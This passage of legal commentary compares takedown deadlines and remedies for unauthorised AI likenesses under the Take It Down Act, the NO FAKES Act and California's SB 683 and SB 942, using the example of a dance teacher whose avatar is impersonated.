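The short deadline also creates a risk of wrongful removal. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and doesn't require them to let the user respond. The NO FAKES Act, despite its faults, would at least provide a counter-notice. Under the Take It Down Act, someone with a grudge could falsely report a consenting adult performer's avatar, and a cautious platform would have good reason to delete it before checking. A reliable consent record would help the platform resist a false report, provided it could still check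 quickly whether the performer had withdrawn consent.

For the dance lessons, the teacher could use California's SB 683, signed in October 2025. It lets a person ask a court for an urgent order against unauthorised commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. If the judge grants a temporary restraining order, the recipient must normally comply within two business days.

Passoja groups SB 683's deadline with the Take It Down Act's 48 hours and SB 942's 96 hours, and argues that manual review can't keep up and that platforms need machine-readable records. The argument is strongest for the 48-hour deadline, because the platform has to judge a stranger's complaint itself, whereas under SB 683 a judge has already looked at the evidence. SB 942's 96 hours are the time a provider has to cancel the licence of a business that disables its AI labels, not a deadline for removing content.

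A judge's review makes wrongful removal less likely, though a temporary order can still rest on one side's account. It also makes SB 683 slower and more expensive than filling in a form. The teacher needs a lawyer and someone to name in the order, and she may know only the stranger's username. She could try to sue the platform instead, but federal law protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has applied that protection to state publicity claims, while the Third Circuit has not. Her quickest remedy may be to report the avatar under the virtual world's own impersonation rules, but the moderators would then have to decide which of the two people the face belongs to.
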